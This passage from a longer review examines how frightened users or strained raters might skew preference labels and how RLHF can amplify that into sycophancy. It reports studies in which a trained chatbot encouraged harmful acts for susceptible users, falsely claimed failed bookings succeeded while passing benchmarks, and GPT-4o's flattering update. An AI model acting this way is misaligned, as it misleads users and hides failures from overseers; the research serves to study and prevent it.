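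This is a good reason not to treat every high rating from an attached or frightened user as an error. Discounting those ratings would also mean ignoring the people who may need kindness most. But the argument holds only if the comfort doesn't depend on a falsehood that will hurt the person later. Someone who feels better because Claude agreed that their family is plotting against them may sincerely call the conversation helpful and then cut off the people who could help them.

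Comforting replies can also fail to relieve anxiety. In the Claude conversations, some anxious users kept asking the same question for reassurance, even after admitting that they couldn't stop. They might sincerely approve of each reply even if the habit was prolonging their anxiety. Asking for a rating days later could reveal some of these problems, though people who still believed something false would probably still approve.

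An answer can be both kind and accurate. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors who took patients' concerns seriously kept them satisfied without giving them everything they requested, although this took longer. In the chest-pain case, an assistant could acknowledge that the pain is frightening, explain that it may turn out to be a strained muscle, and still tell the user to see a doctor today. The user might be as grateful for that answer as for reassurance alone, and a thumbs up would look the same for both.

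## The emotional state of paid raters

A paid rater comparing two answers about a stranger's chest pain isn't frightened for their own heart and has no bond with the assistant, so using raters from outside the conversation should remove much of the distortion that comes from users. But raters have their own moods, and some spend their working day reading upsetting material. If a feeling with one cause can affect a judgement about something else, strain at work could influence the labels.

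### Mistaking a mood for a judgement

People often judge something by how they feel about it, so someone who is already in a bad mood may mistake that mood for a reaction to what they are judging. Psychologists call this idea "mood as information."

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) describes two tests of whether mood affects how people judge their lives. In one, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail. In the other, 84 people answered questions on sunny or rainy days. In both, people in a good mood reported more satisfaction with their lives as a whole than people in a bad mood. But when the researchers led people to blame their bad mood on something temporary and irrelevant, the mood no longer lowered their answers. The same step made no difference to people in a good mood.

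The students who described a sad event might have judged their lives harshly because the event was on their minds, regardless of their mood. Schwarz and Clore say in a later retrospective that they deliberately chose a method that favoured this kind of explanation. If the memory had been responsible, offering the students another explanation for their mood should not have softened their judgments, because the memory was still there.

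The weather result has not held up. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, cites an Australian study with 90,000 observations and a US study of a million people, neither of which found that weather affected life satisfaction. The original effect, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, was also implausibly large. Other research found a gap of only about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about misattributing a mood, and that the large surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the failure to find an effect doesn't refute the theory, since rain may just be a poor way to change how people feel.

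*Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic* (O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) tested a stronger cause of low mood, the pandemic itself. The researchers telephoned 200 kidney transplant patients who were isolating at home. They asked a randomly chosen group how the pandemic was making them feel, then asked everyone about their lives. Patients who heard the extra question rated their life satisfaction 1.01 points higher out of ten, and their happiness at that moment 0.64 points higher. The researchers concluded that the question let patients blame the pandemic for their mood. But identifying the cause of a mood should stop it from affecting other judgements and need not improve the mood itself, so some patients may simply have been glad that somebody asked.

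*Affect and satisfaction time dependency* found that people's satisfaction was closely related to their current feelings, but the study was correlational, so it couldn't establish that the feelings caused the satisfaction.

Raters judge other people's writing, so experiments on judging others are closer to their work, but the results are weaker. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* pooled 50 studies in which researchers disgusted people, for example with a taste or smell, before or while they judged somebody's behaviour. Disgust made the judgements harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations, and the effect disappeared after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In a well-known experiment with 57 people, those given a bitter drink judged more harshly than those given a neutral or sweet one. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*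 repeated it in 11 studies with 1,137 people and found little to no support for that result.

Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) disagree in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*. They pooled 101 studies and found a much larger effect of 0.40. However, 49 of those studies were correlational, and people who are easily disgusted may hold strict moral views for other reasons. Salvo and colleagues also found that moral attitudes were more strongly related to being easily disgusted than to feeling disgusted at the time. Results for pride are also inconsistent. In *Does incidental pride increase competency evaluation of others who appear careless?*, proud participants rated a stranger as more competent in a laboratory experiment, but a larger online experiment did not reproduce the result.

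A passing feeling therefore seems to have little effect on how people judge others. But a sip of a bitter drink is a poor substitute for strain at work, which can last for months.

### Depressed parents and their children's problems

Research on depressed parents is a closer comparison, because it concerns a lasting state and judgements about someone else. Clinicians often rely on a mother's account of her child's behaviour. According to the depression-distortion hypothesis, depression makes her see more problems than the child has. A competing theory is that depressed mothers report more accurately because they are quicker to notice distress.

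*Does Mother–Child Interaction Mediate the Relation Between Maternal Depressive Symptoms* found that mothers with more depressive symptoms reported more mental health problems in their children. The children did not report more depressive symptoms, which the paper takes as evidence that the mothers' reports were distorted. But children can also miss or hide their problems. *Parent-adolescent informant discrepancy on the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* warns that neither the parent's nor the child's account is a gold standard. It adds that more difficulties would be expected in a family where a parent is unwell, since parents and children affect each other.

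Comparing mothers' ratings with teachers' hasn't settled whether depression distorts how mothers rate their children. *Factors associated with parent-teacher hyperactivity/inattention screening discrepancy* describes one study in which depressed mothers tended to give attention problems higher ratings than teachers did, and another in which depressed mothers disagreed with teachers less than other mothers did. Teachers also see the child only at school, and the child may behave worse at home.

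Parents and children usually share genes as well, so both may be prone to the same disorders. *The effects of maternal depression on their perception* avoids this problem by studying 222 children whom Finnish families had adopted from abroad. On average, the mothers reported fewer problems than the children, and the size of the gap depended on the mothers' depressive symptoms. Where mothers generally report too few problems, a mother with more depressive symptoms could be more accurate. *Longitudinal Linkages Between Parent-Child Discrepancies in Reports on Parental Autonomy Support* found no link between parents' depressive symptoms and disagreement with their children, although the disagreement was about how much the parents encouraged independence, rather than about the children's problems.

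The same uncertainty would arise with raters. Suppose raters who have read hundreds of messages from people in crisis prefer gentler answers than their colleagues do. Their experience may have biased them, or it may have taught them how a blunt answer feels to someone in distress. The difference between the two groups would not show which group was right.

### The hypothesis about strained raters

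Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained psychological strain makes raters favour answers that acknowledge the user's feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, and mirror them at length before turning to advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". Unlike sycophancy, it doesn't depend on the user having an opinion to agree with. In the chest-pain case, a strained rater would favour an answer that dwells on how frightening the week must have been and only later mentions a doctor, even if the user had said nothing about the cause.

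Strain could affect raters' labels in two ways. If an employer moves raters between ranking answers and safety labelling, in which workers mark violent, abusive or otherwise harmful content, they may carry strain over from the safety work. Their preferences should then change after a period of that work. Ranking answers can also be distressing when the prompts concern self-harm or abuse. If that distress affects the labels, preferences should drift within a single session as the share of such prompts rises.

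The argument is weakest on the direction of the proposed bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk appeal partly to mood as information, but a bad mood could make a rater like both answers less. An equal effect on both answers cancels out when the rater compares them, as an attached user's goodwill does. To explain why strained raters would favour validating answers, they rely on attachment theory, in which distress makes people seek closeness and safety. That theory is about people who want comfort for themselves, whereas a rater is reading kind words meant for somebody else. A rater worn out by other people's distress might equally lose patience with long expressions of sympathy and choose the brisker answer.

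### Predictions and tests

The paper compares the hypothesis with a simpler account, in which training just makes a model warmer and more agreeable everywhere.

| What to examine | If strain affected the labels | If training only increased warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices over time | Preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content | Preferences stay stable |
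| Kinds of prompt | The pattern is strongest for trauma and loneliness, weakest for neutral questions | Warmth rises about equally everywhere |
| Replies to distressed users | Much more validation than redirection | A balance of the two |
| Borderline safety prompts, such as suicidal thoughts | More supportive engagement | More refusals, often formulaic |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also predict that models trained by different groups of raters, under different conditions, will differ most in their replies to emotional prompts and least in their replies to neutral ones.

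Outsiders can't test the first row of the table, because it requires records of what each rater saw and chose. For the rest, the paper proposes an audit of the models' answers. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, both with and without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Software then measures features such as how early validation appears and how often the answer hedges. One measure compares the number of sentences that validate the user, $V$, with the number that redirect them towards advice or help, $R$:

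$$\text{validation-to-redirection ratio} = \frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

An answer with four validating sentences and one that recommends a doctor scores 2.5. An answer with one validating sentence and three of advice scores 0.5. Adding one to each count avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no advice.

A high score would not be enough to tell why the model writes that way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several rival explanations for differences between models. A company may want its model to be emotionally engaging, and a system prompt or later training may change its manner. Features such as voice may make a model seem warmer, and users may see emotion in it that isn't there. The audit's comparison between kinds of prompt helps rule out only the explanation that training raises warmth everywhere. Calm raters with good judgement, or a developer who wanted a tactful assistant, would also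 reward sympathy mainly in replies to distressed people, where it is most appropriate.

Researchers with access to raters' records could better test the hypothesis by checking whether raters' choices drift as they see more distressing prompts. Drift that remained after adjusting for changes in topic, model version and instructions would support the hypothesis. Researchers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts labels held back from training, but this would not reveal the problem if the same strained raters had produced those labels too.

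Nobody has tested the hypothesis on proprietary preference data. The paper proposes a pilot study but reports no results. The pilot would compare three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an openly available model, to see whether the measures are reliable and whether the pattern changes as training proceeds. But GPT-4o rated the newly generated answers used in that model's preference training, so the pilot could show whether preference training passes on a style from one model to another, but not whether strain changes human labels.

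### Pay, pressure and distressing material

Strain is best documented among people who moderate content or label it for safety. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise reports of repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, heavy daily workloads, little mental health support, insecure contracts and pressure to keep working while distressed. They cite a 2023 *Time* investigation into OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic.

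Much less is known about the people who rank answers. Reports describe low pay, insecure contracts, heavy workloads and limited support as common across data work. In 2024, for example, *SFGATE* covered accusations of widespread wage theft against the data company Scale AI. AI companies often hire labellers and evaluators through a small number of contractors, so it is plausible that some preference raters work under similar conditions. But public sources rarely show whether the same people do both safety labelling and ranking, or what they had read before a particular comparison. Conditions in moderation are therefore not evidence of the conditions in which people ranked answers for any given model.

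Poor conditions could also affect labels without changing raters' emotions. A rater who has to hurry may choose the longer answer, or the one with the friendlier opening, because those features are quick to spot. If many raters did this, the resulting distortion would look much like the one in the hypothesis.

The timing of the work may matter as well. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral, among other options. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they were labeling without much thought.

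The three students' agreement was 98 on tweets they all labelled within a minute of one another, but 65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. They spread out the later batches most, around assignment deadlines and the end of the semester, so the effects of scheduling and fatigue are hard to separate. Agreement scores also would not reflect any effect of fatigue that all three shared. Nobody recorded the students' moods, and classifying a tweet is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

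*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) reports fewer labelling errors when a system chose annotators partly by their mood and fatigue. The annotators were simulated, and Mortágua designed them to perform worse when tired. The result shows that such a system could help if mood and fatigue affect real annotators' accuracy, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### Raters who don't recognise their own choices

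Direct evidence from AI rating tasks suggests that many preferences are weak to begin with. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read a series of prompts with two AI answers side by side and picked the better one. On the next page, they saw the answer they had chosen and were asked to justify their decision. Four times per person, Wu secretly replaced it with the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

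Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. For a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the rejected answer in its place and praised it as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it at a similar rate when people chose between photographs of faces.

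Some participants may have noticed more than they admitted. Eleven people accounted for the 18 detected swaps, and another nine described the trick in a later questionnaire but had not reported it at the time. Some justifications matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so these participants may have remembered their reasons without noticing that the text had changed.

The 91% does not measure how often preference labels are wrong. In ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers, and a participant's original choice would already be recorded before they began explaining it. Many of the pairs may also have been close, which would give participants little reason to remember which answer they preferred. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

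The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on raters' explanations. If people can sincerely defend an answer they rejected, a sensible justification doesn't show that they had good reasons when they chose. The experiment provides no evidence about the effect of emotion, because Wu neither changed nor measured participants' moods. A mood might easily change a weak preference, but testing that would require a different experiment.

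### Raters who contradict themselves

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who gave different scores to the same or similar material. In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations and ratings, one person scored an AI's reply to "Hello" on three occasions. Each time the AI gave a greeting and an offer of help, and the scores were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The rater probably had no real opinion about the greeting and gave a number because the task required one.

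The researchers also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Of the paired ratings for prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the participants rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Random noise that averaged out would not produce this difference. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent participants changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

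The scale could explain part of the difference. The researchers counted two scores for similar prompts as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. Someone who scored every prompt between 90 and 100 could never be counted as inconsistent, however carelessly they worked, so severe raters may look more consistent than they are. The researchers also had no independent record of which prompts were harmful, so the 18.6% shows how much the verdicts depend on which raters are included, not how many verdicts were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

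Inattention could also cause the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the wording and content of the prompts. Careful people can still lose concentration occasionally, but these findings make it unlikely that carelessness explains all the inconsistencies.

This study didn't test emotion either. The researchers found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained little or none of the variation in consistency, which counts against the idea that a recognisable type of person produces bad labels. But the same person might still be consistent on a calm day and erratic after several hours of distressing prompts.

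Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether stress makes raters favour validating answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because the material could retraumatise people. If each rater judged some of the same pairs of answers in both conditions, researchers could count how often their choices changed and check whether the changes favoured validating answers or went equally in both directions.

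## How a distortion in the labels reaches the trained model

If fear or strain sways people's ratings even slightly, a reward model preserves the distortion, and optimisation can turn it into a large change in what the chatbot writes. This can happen even though most people are probably calm when they judge an answer and developers collect judgements from a great many of them.

### A three-point distortion, step by step

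Let $f$ be the fraction of labels that come from people in a distorting state, such as fear, and let $\delta$ be how much that state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer about chest pain. If calm people choose it with probability $p_0$, the labels as a whole favour it with probability

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With the illustrative figures from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk used earlier, $f = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the average preference moves by three points. If calm people would split evenly, it goes from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will score the comforting answer higher by

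$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

The two answers would have had the same score without the distortion. Because of it, optimisation multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over the other by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, another illustrative value, the factor is about 3.3. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before optimisation, it now favours the comforting one by roughly 77 to 23.

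The table shows how often the trained chatbot gives the comforting answer if its starting model gave both answers equally often. The last two columns are for a pair in which calm people narrowly prefer the blunt answer.

| KL penalty ($\lambda$) | Calm people split evenly, labels distorted | Calm people choose comfort 48% of the time, no distortion | Calm people choose comfort 48% of the time, labels distorted |
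|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 46% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 31% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 17% | 69% |

When calm people narrowly prefer the blunt answer, harder optimisation should make the chatbot blunter. It does if the labels are undistorted, but the same training on distorted labels makes the chatbot more comforting.

The distortion matters most for close pairs. If calm people chose the comforting answer only 10% of the time, three extra percentage points would multiply the trained model's odds of giving it by about 19 at $\lambda = 0.1$, a much larger factor than before. But those odds would start below one in a billion, so users would still almost never see it.

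These figures assume that the reward model fits every pair exactly and that training reaches its ideal solution, and neither is true in practice. The fitted reward model may not reflect a shift in a single pair, but it probably will reflect one that recurs across a whole class of prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that no one has yet measured the size of the effect in real systems.

### Taking the penalty away

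Without a KL penalty, the chatbot that maximises reward gives only the highest-scoring answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a pair in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. Maximising the reward makes the model give the majority's answer every time, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse", and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the result as a theorem. For the pair in which calm people choose comfort 48% of the time, a distortion that raised the figure to 51% would change the chatbot from never comforting the user to always doing so.

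The penalty can also introduce a bias because it holds the chatbot near its starting model. If that model gives the comforting answer 80% of the time and raters split evenly, the two answers get equal scores and the trained chatbot still gives the comforting answer 80% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that a perfectly trained chatbot would reproduce the raters' split. In tests on two fairly small language models, a version of this method brought the models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences on the researchers' measure.

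Their method would keep a three-point distortion from growing to 27 points, but would not remove it. The method also suits questions of taste better than questions about chest pain, because a chatbot should not give a dangerous answer 40% of the time just because 40% of raters chose it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to show that RLHF improves welfare if the objective is stable and matches what people need, but can magnify errors in a reward that does not match true quality.

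### Why correlated raters hide the shift

Raters who work under shared conditions provide less information than their numbers suggest. If $N$ raters work in clusters of $n$, and the labels within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. This is the source of the earlier figure of 48, for 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls to 25.

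The correlation leaves $f\delta$ unchanged because the expected average depends only on how likely each person is to choose comfort, not on whether they tend to choose it together. But it makes the average vary much more from one set of clusters to another. With 1,000 independent labels, the typical chance error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a three-point shift would be barely visible. With the equivalent of 48 independent labels, the error is about seven points, and a developer looking for the shift could easily miss it.

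Hiring more people at the same five contractors would hardly help. Even with thousands of raters at each contractor, the formula never gives more than the equivalent of 50 independent raters, because they still work under only five sets of shared conditions. A developer would learn more from a few raters at each of many contractors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so the figure of 48 is illustrative, like the others.

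### Which behaviours optimisation amplifies

A real chatbot can phrase an answer in different ways, and many of these answers may share a behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation makes a behaviour more common if it is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers, and less common if it is under-represented. More precisely, the change depends on the covariance, across the starting model's answers, between showing the behaviour and $e^{r/\lambda}$.

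For a behaviour that each answer either shows or doesn't, their result amounts to multiplying the odds by a ratio:

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

For sycophancy, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. With only one answer of each kind, the ratio is the $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$ from the chest-pain example.

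The distortion does less harm if the model rarely agrees with users to begin with. Multiplying the odds of agreement by 3.3 raises the rate from 50% to 77%, but from 1% to only about 3%. A model that already corrects nearly everyone therefore changes little, unless the reward strongly favours agreement.

The ratio also depends heavily on unusually high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth is excellent and scores 3. Agreement has the higher average score, and with $\lambda = 2$, training raises its share of answers from 50% to 55%. But with $\lambda = 0.5$, that share falls to 15%, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the excellent corrections. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering answers can make a model more sycophantic even if corrections score better on average.

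Best-of-N follows a similar rule, except that only an answer's rank matters. In the earlier example, four draws nearly always produced a comforting answer because every comforting answer was assumed to outscore every blunt one. Real answers also differ in many other ways that affect their scores. If the scores of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and comforting answers score 0.12 points higher on average, the share of comforting answers would rise from 50% to about 53% with four draws and about 57% with 64. A small distortion in the reward model is therefore less dangerous under best-of-N than the earlier example suggests.

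### From comparisons to a reward gap

To predict sycophancy from the labels, Shapira and colleagues look at comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user's false belief, $y_1$, and one that corrects it, $y_0$. Their statistic is the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

The average covers all such mixed pairs for one prompt, weighted by how often the starting model would write each answer. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, are left out because they don't show which group people prefer. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, $B$ equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. When $B$ is positive, gentle optimisation makes the chatbot more sycophantic on that prompt.

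Log-odds give extra weight to strong preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer a typical agreeing answer to a correction, but one agreeing answer in ten is so dangerous that 99% reject it. People then prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of all comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09. Very gentle optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. Training with $\lambda = 1$ would instead raise the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 57%, because the chatbot would mostly stop giving the dangerous answers and give more of the popular ones. A negative $B$ therefore doesn't rule out sycophancy under stronger optimisation.

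Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement either because they like an answer that feels supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they have made the same mistake as the user. Shared mistakes should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so the researchers conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models. They didn't test the conjecture, but it would apply to a frightened user who rates the reply to their own question.

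### How often agreement earned more reward

To measure reward gaps, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In another, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

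For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers then used best-of-N with a separate language model. Choosing from more answers made that model agree with the user more often on prompts where agreement had earned more reward, and made it less sycophantic on the rest, where corrections had earned more. So optimisation can improve accuracy when the reward favours corrections.

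They also found that a version of the language model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting model. This is weaker evidence for their explanation, because the reward used in that training may have differed from the ones they measured.

The 30–40% figure also has problems. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to an encouraging or confident style as well as to agreement. They also didn't control for length. Some prompts contained no real false belief, such as one in which the user asks the chatbot's favourite colour and guesses blue.

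The reward models were small compared with those in commercial systems. A test of a reward model used for Claude found no strong preference for harmful replies, but the test covered different behaviours. Trivia questions also do not show what happens when the user is afraid. Raters might be more reluctant to reward a correction that frightens someone, or they might take more care because a mistake could be dangerous.

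### Corrupting labels on purpose

To test how well reward models tolerate wrong labels, Wu took Anthropic's public dataset of about 161,000 labelled comparisons and swapped the winner and loser in a randomly chosen 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on each version, then tested them all on the same 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

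Wu measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the preferred answer scores on average. By Wu's estimate, the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Simple arithmetic gives a similar range. If a fraction $s$ of labels are swapped at random, a true preference of $p$ appears as

$$p - s(2p-1)$$

Flipping a share $s$ of the labels at random multiplies the score difference between two closely matched responses by $1-2s$, so the difference should halve when 25% of labels are flipped. For a pair that 95% of people agree on, it should halve at about 15%. The larger model held up better than this calculation predicts.

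Accuracy, how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, was much less sensitive. With 10% of the labels swapped, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Even at 30%, the smaller model was right more than 61% of the time. Accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, not on how much higher, so it can stay nearly the same while the scores move closer together. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss that the reward signal had become much weaker.

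As the labels got worse, the reward models also relied more on length. For the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. If labels carry less information about quality, superficial features can influence the score more.

Wu also reversed only the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, reversing the close pairs changed which answer scored higher in 40% of test comparisons, about twice as many as reversing 30% at random. This is worrying because raters in Wu's other experiment often failed to recognise their own choices, and people are probably easiest to sway when two answers seem about equally good. But the test reversed every label in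 the selected group, whereas fear or strain would change only some of them.

Finally, Wu used the corrupted reward models to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts (best-of-N), then scored the chosen answers with the uncorrupted model. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than randomly picked ones. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the method was working.

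None of these experiments reproduced an emotional distortion. Random swaps resemble careless clicks and only move each pair closer to a tie. If calm people choose the comforting answer 48% of the time, swapping 30% of labels at random raises that to 49.2%, so most labels still favour the blunt answer, whereas the three-point distortion reversed the result. The 16% and 33% thresholds are therefore not safe limits for errors that all favour the same kind of answer.

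### When a few users are enough

The opening example assumes that distorted and undistorted labels mix on the same prompt. This would often be true of paid raters, since the chatbot gets no information about who will judge its answer. But users reveal much more about themselves, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to treat different users differently.

Suppose 2% of users are frightened and prefer comforting replies 65% of the time, while everyone else prefers them 50% of the time. For simplicity, this treats users' ratings as comparisons. If the reward model can't distinguish the two groups, the average preference for comfort rises by only 0.3 percentage points, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the chatbot comforts everyone 53% of the time. If the frightened users' messages reveal their fear, the reward model can learn their preference separately. The chatbot then comforts them 99.8% of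 the time and everyone else 50% of the time. Its overall rate is 51%, lower than when it treated everyone alike, so someone checking only the average would see almost nothing wrong.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this kind of selective behaviour in simulations reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users approved of encouragement, and others of sensible advice.

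Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Because users disliked hearing about failures, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to stop the harmful advice, but it made the model look safer on the benchmarks. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users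 out of booking.

The simulations probably made susceptible users easier to spot than they are in reality. The researchers had an AI model write users' backgrounds, and it described the susceptible ones as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted without these descriptions, but the two groups still gave far more consistent ratings than real people would. The study is best taken as evidence that a rare type of user can shape how a model treats similar people. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

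### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tried something similar with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. Hearts were most common in a few kinds of conversation, including those where people bonded with the AI, and users often left them at the end of a chat. The training data counted every message without a heart as a negative example, even if the user liked it.

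Han and colleagues combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a small weight on the heart reward than to the version without it, and 28% more when the weight was three times as large. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. When the training was pushed too far, the chatbot kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

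The helpfulness and safety scores from the other two reward models fell. Helpfulness fell further with the larger weight, while safety fell by a similar amount with both weights. The researchers considered the smaller weight a good balance. They had also found that the heart model sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave. A reward model can therefore predict people's reactions very well and still reward the wrong thing. As evidence that hearts measure satisfaction, Han and colleagues report that users who gave more of them early on were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. But that link could also reflect attachment, and it doesn't show that the chatbot's advice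 was sound.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it to ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably added to the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers.

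Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a blunt answer 0.3 points higher than a comforting one, while users' ratings score the comforting answer 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the blunt answer leads by 0.14, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the chatbot gives the comforting answer 20% of the time. If the two signals have equal weight, with the same scores, the comforting answer leads by 0.1 and the chatbot gives it 73% of the time.

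Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

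OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't compare the update with an otherwise identical model trained without users' ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

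OpenAI noticed the problem within about two days of completing the release. OpenAI would probably have taken longer if the model had behaved this way only with its most susceptible users, as the model in Williams and colleagues' simulations did.

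## Interview methods from medicine, surveys and policing

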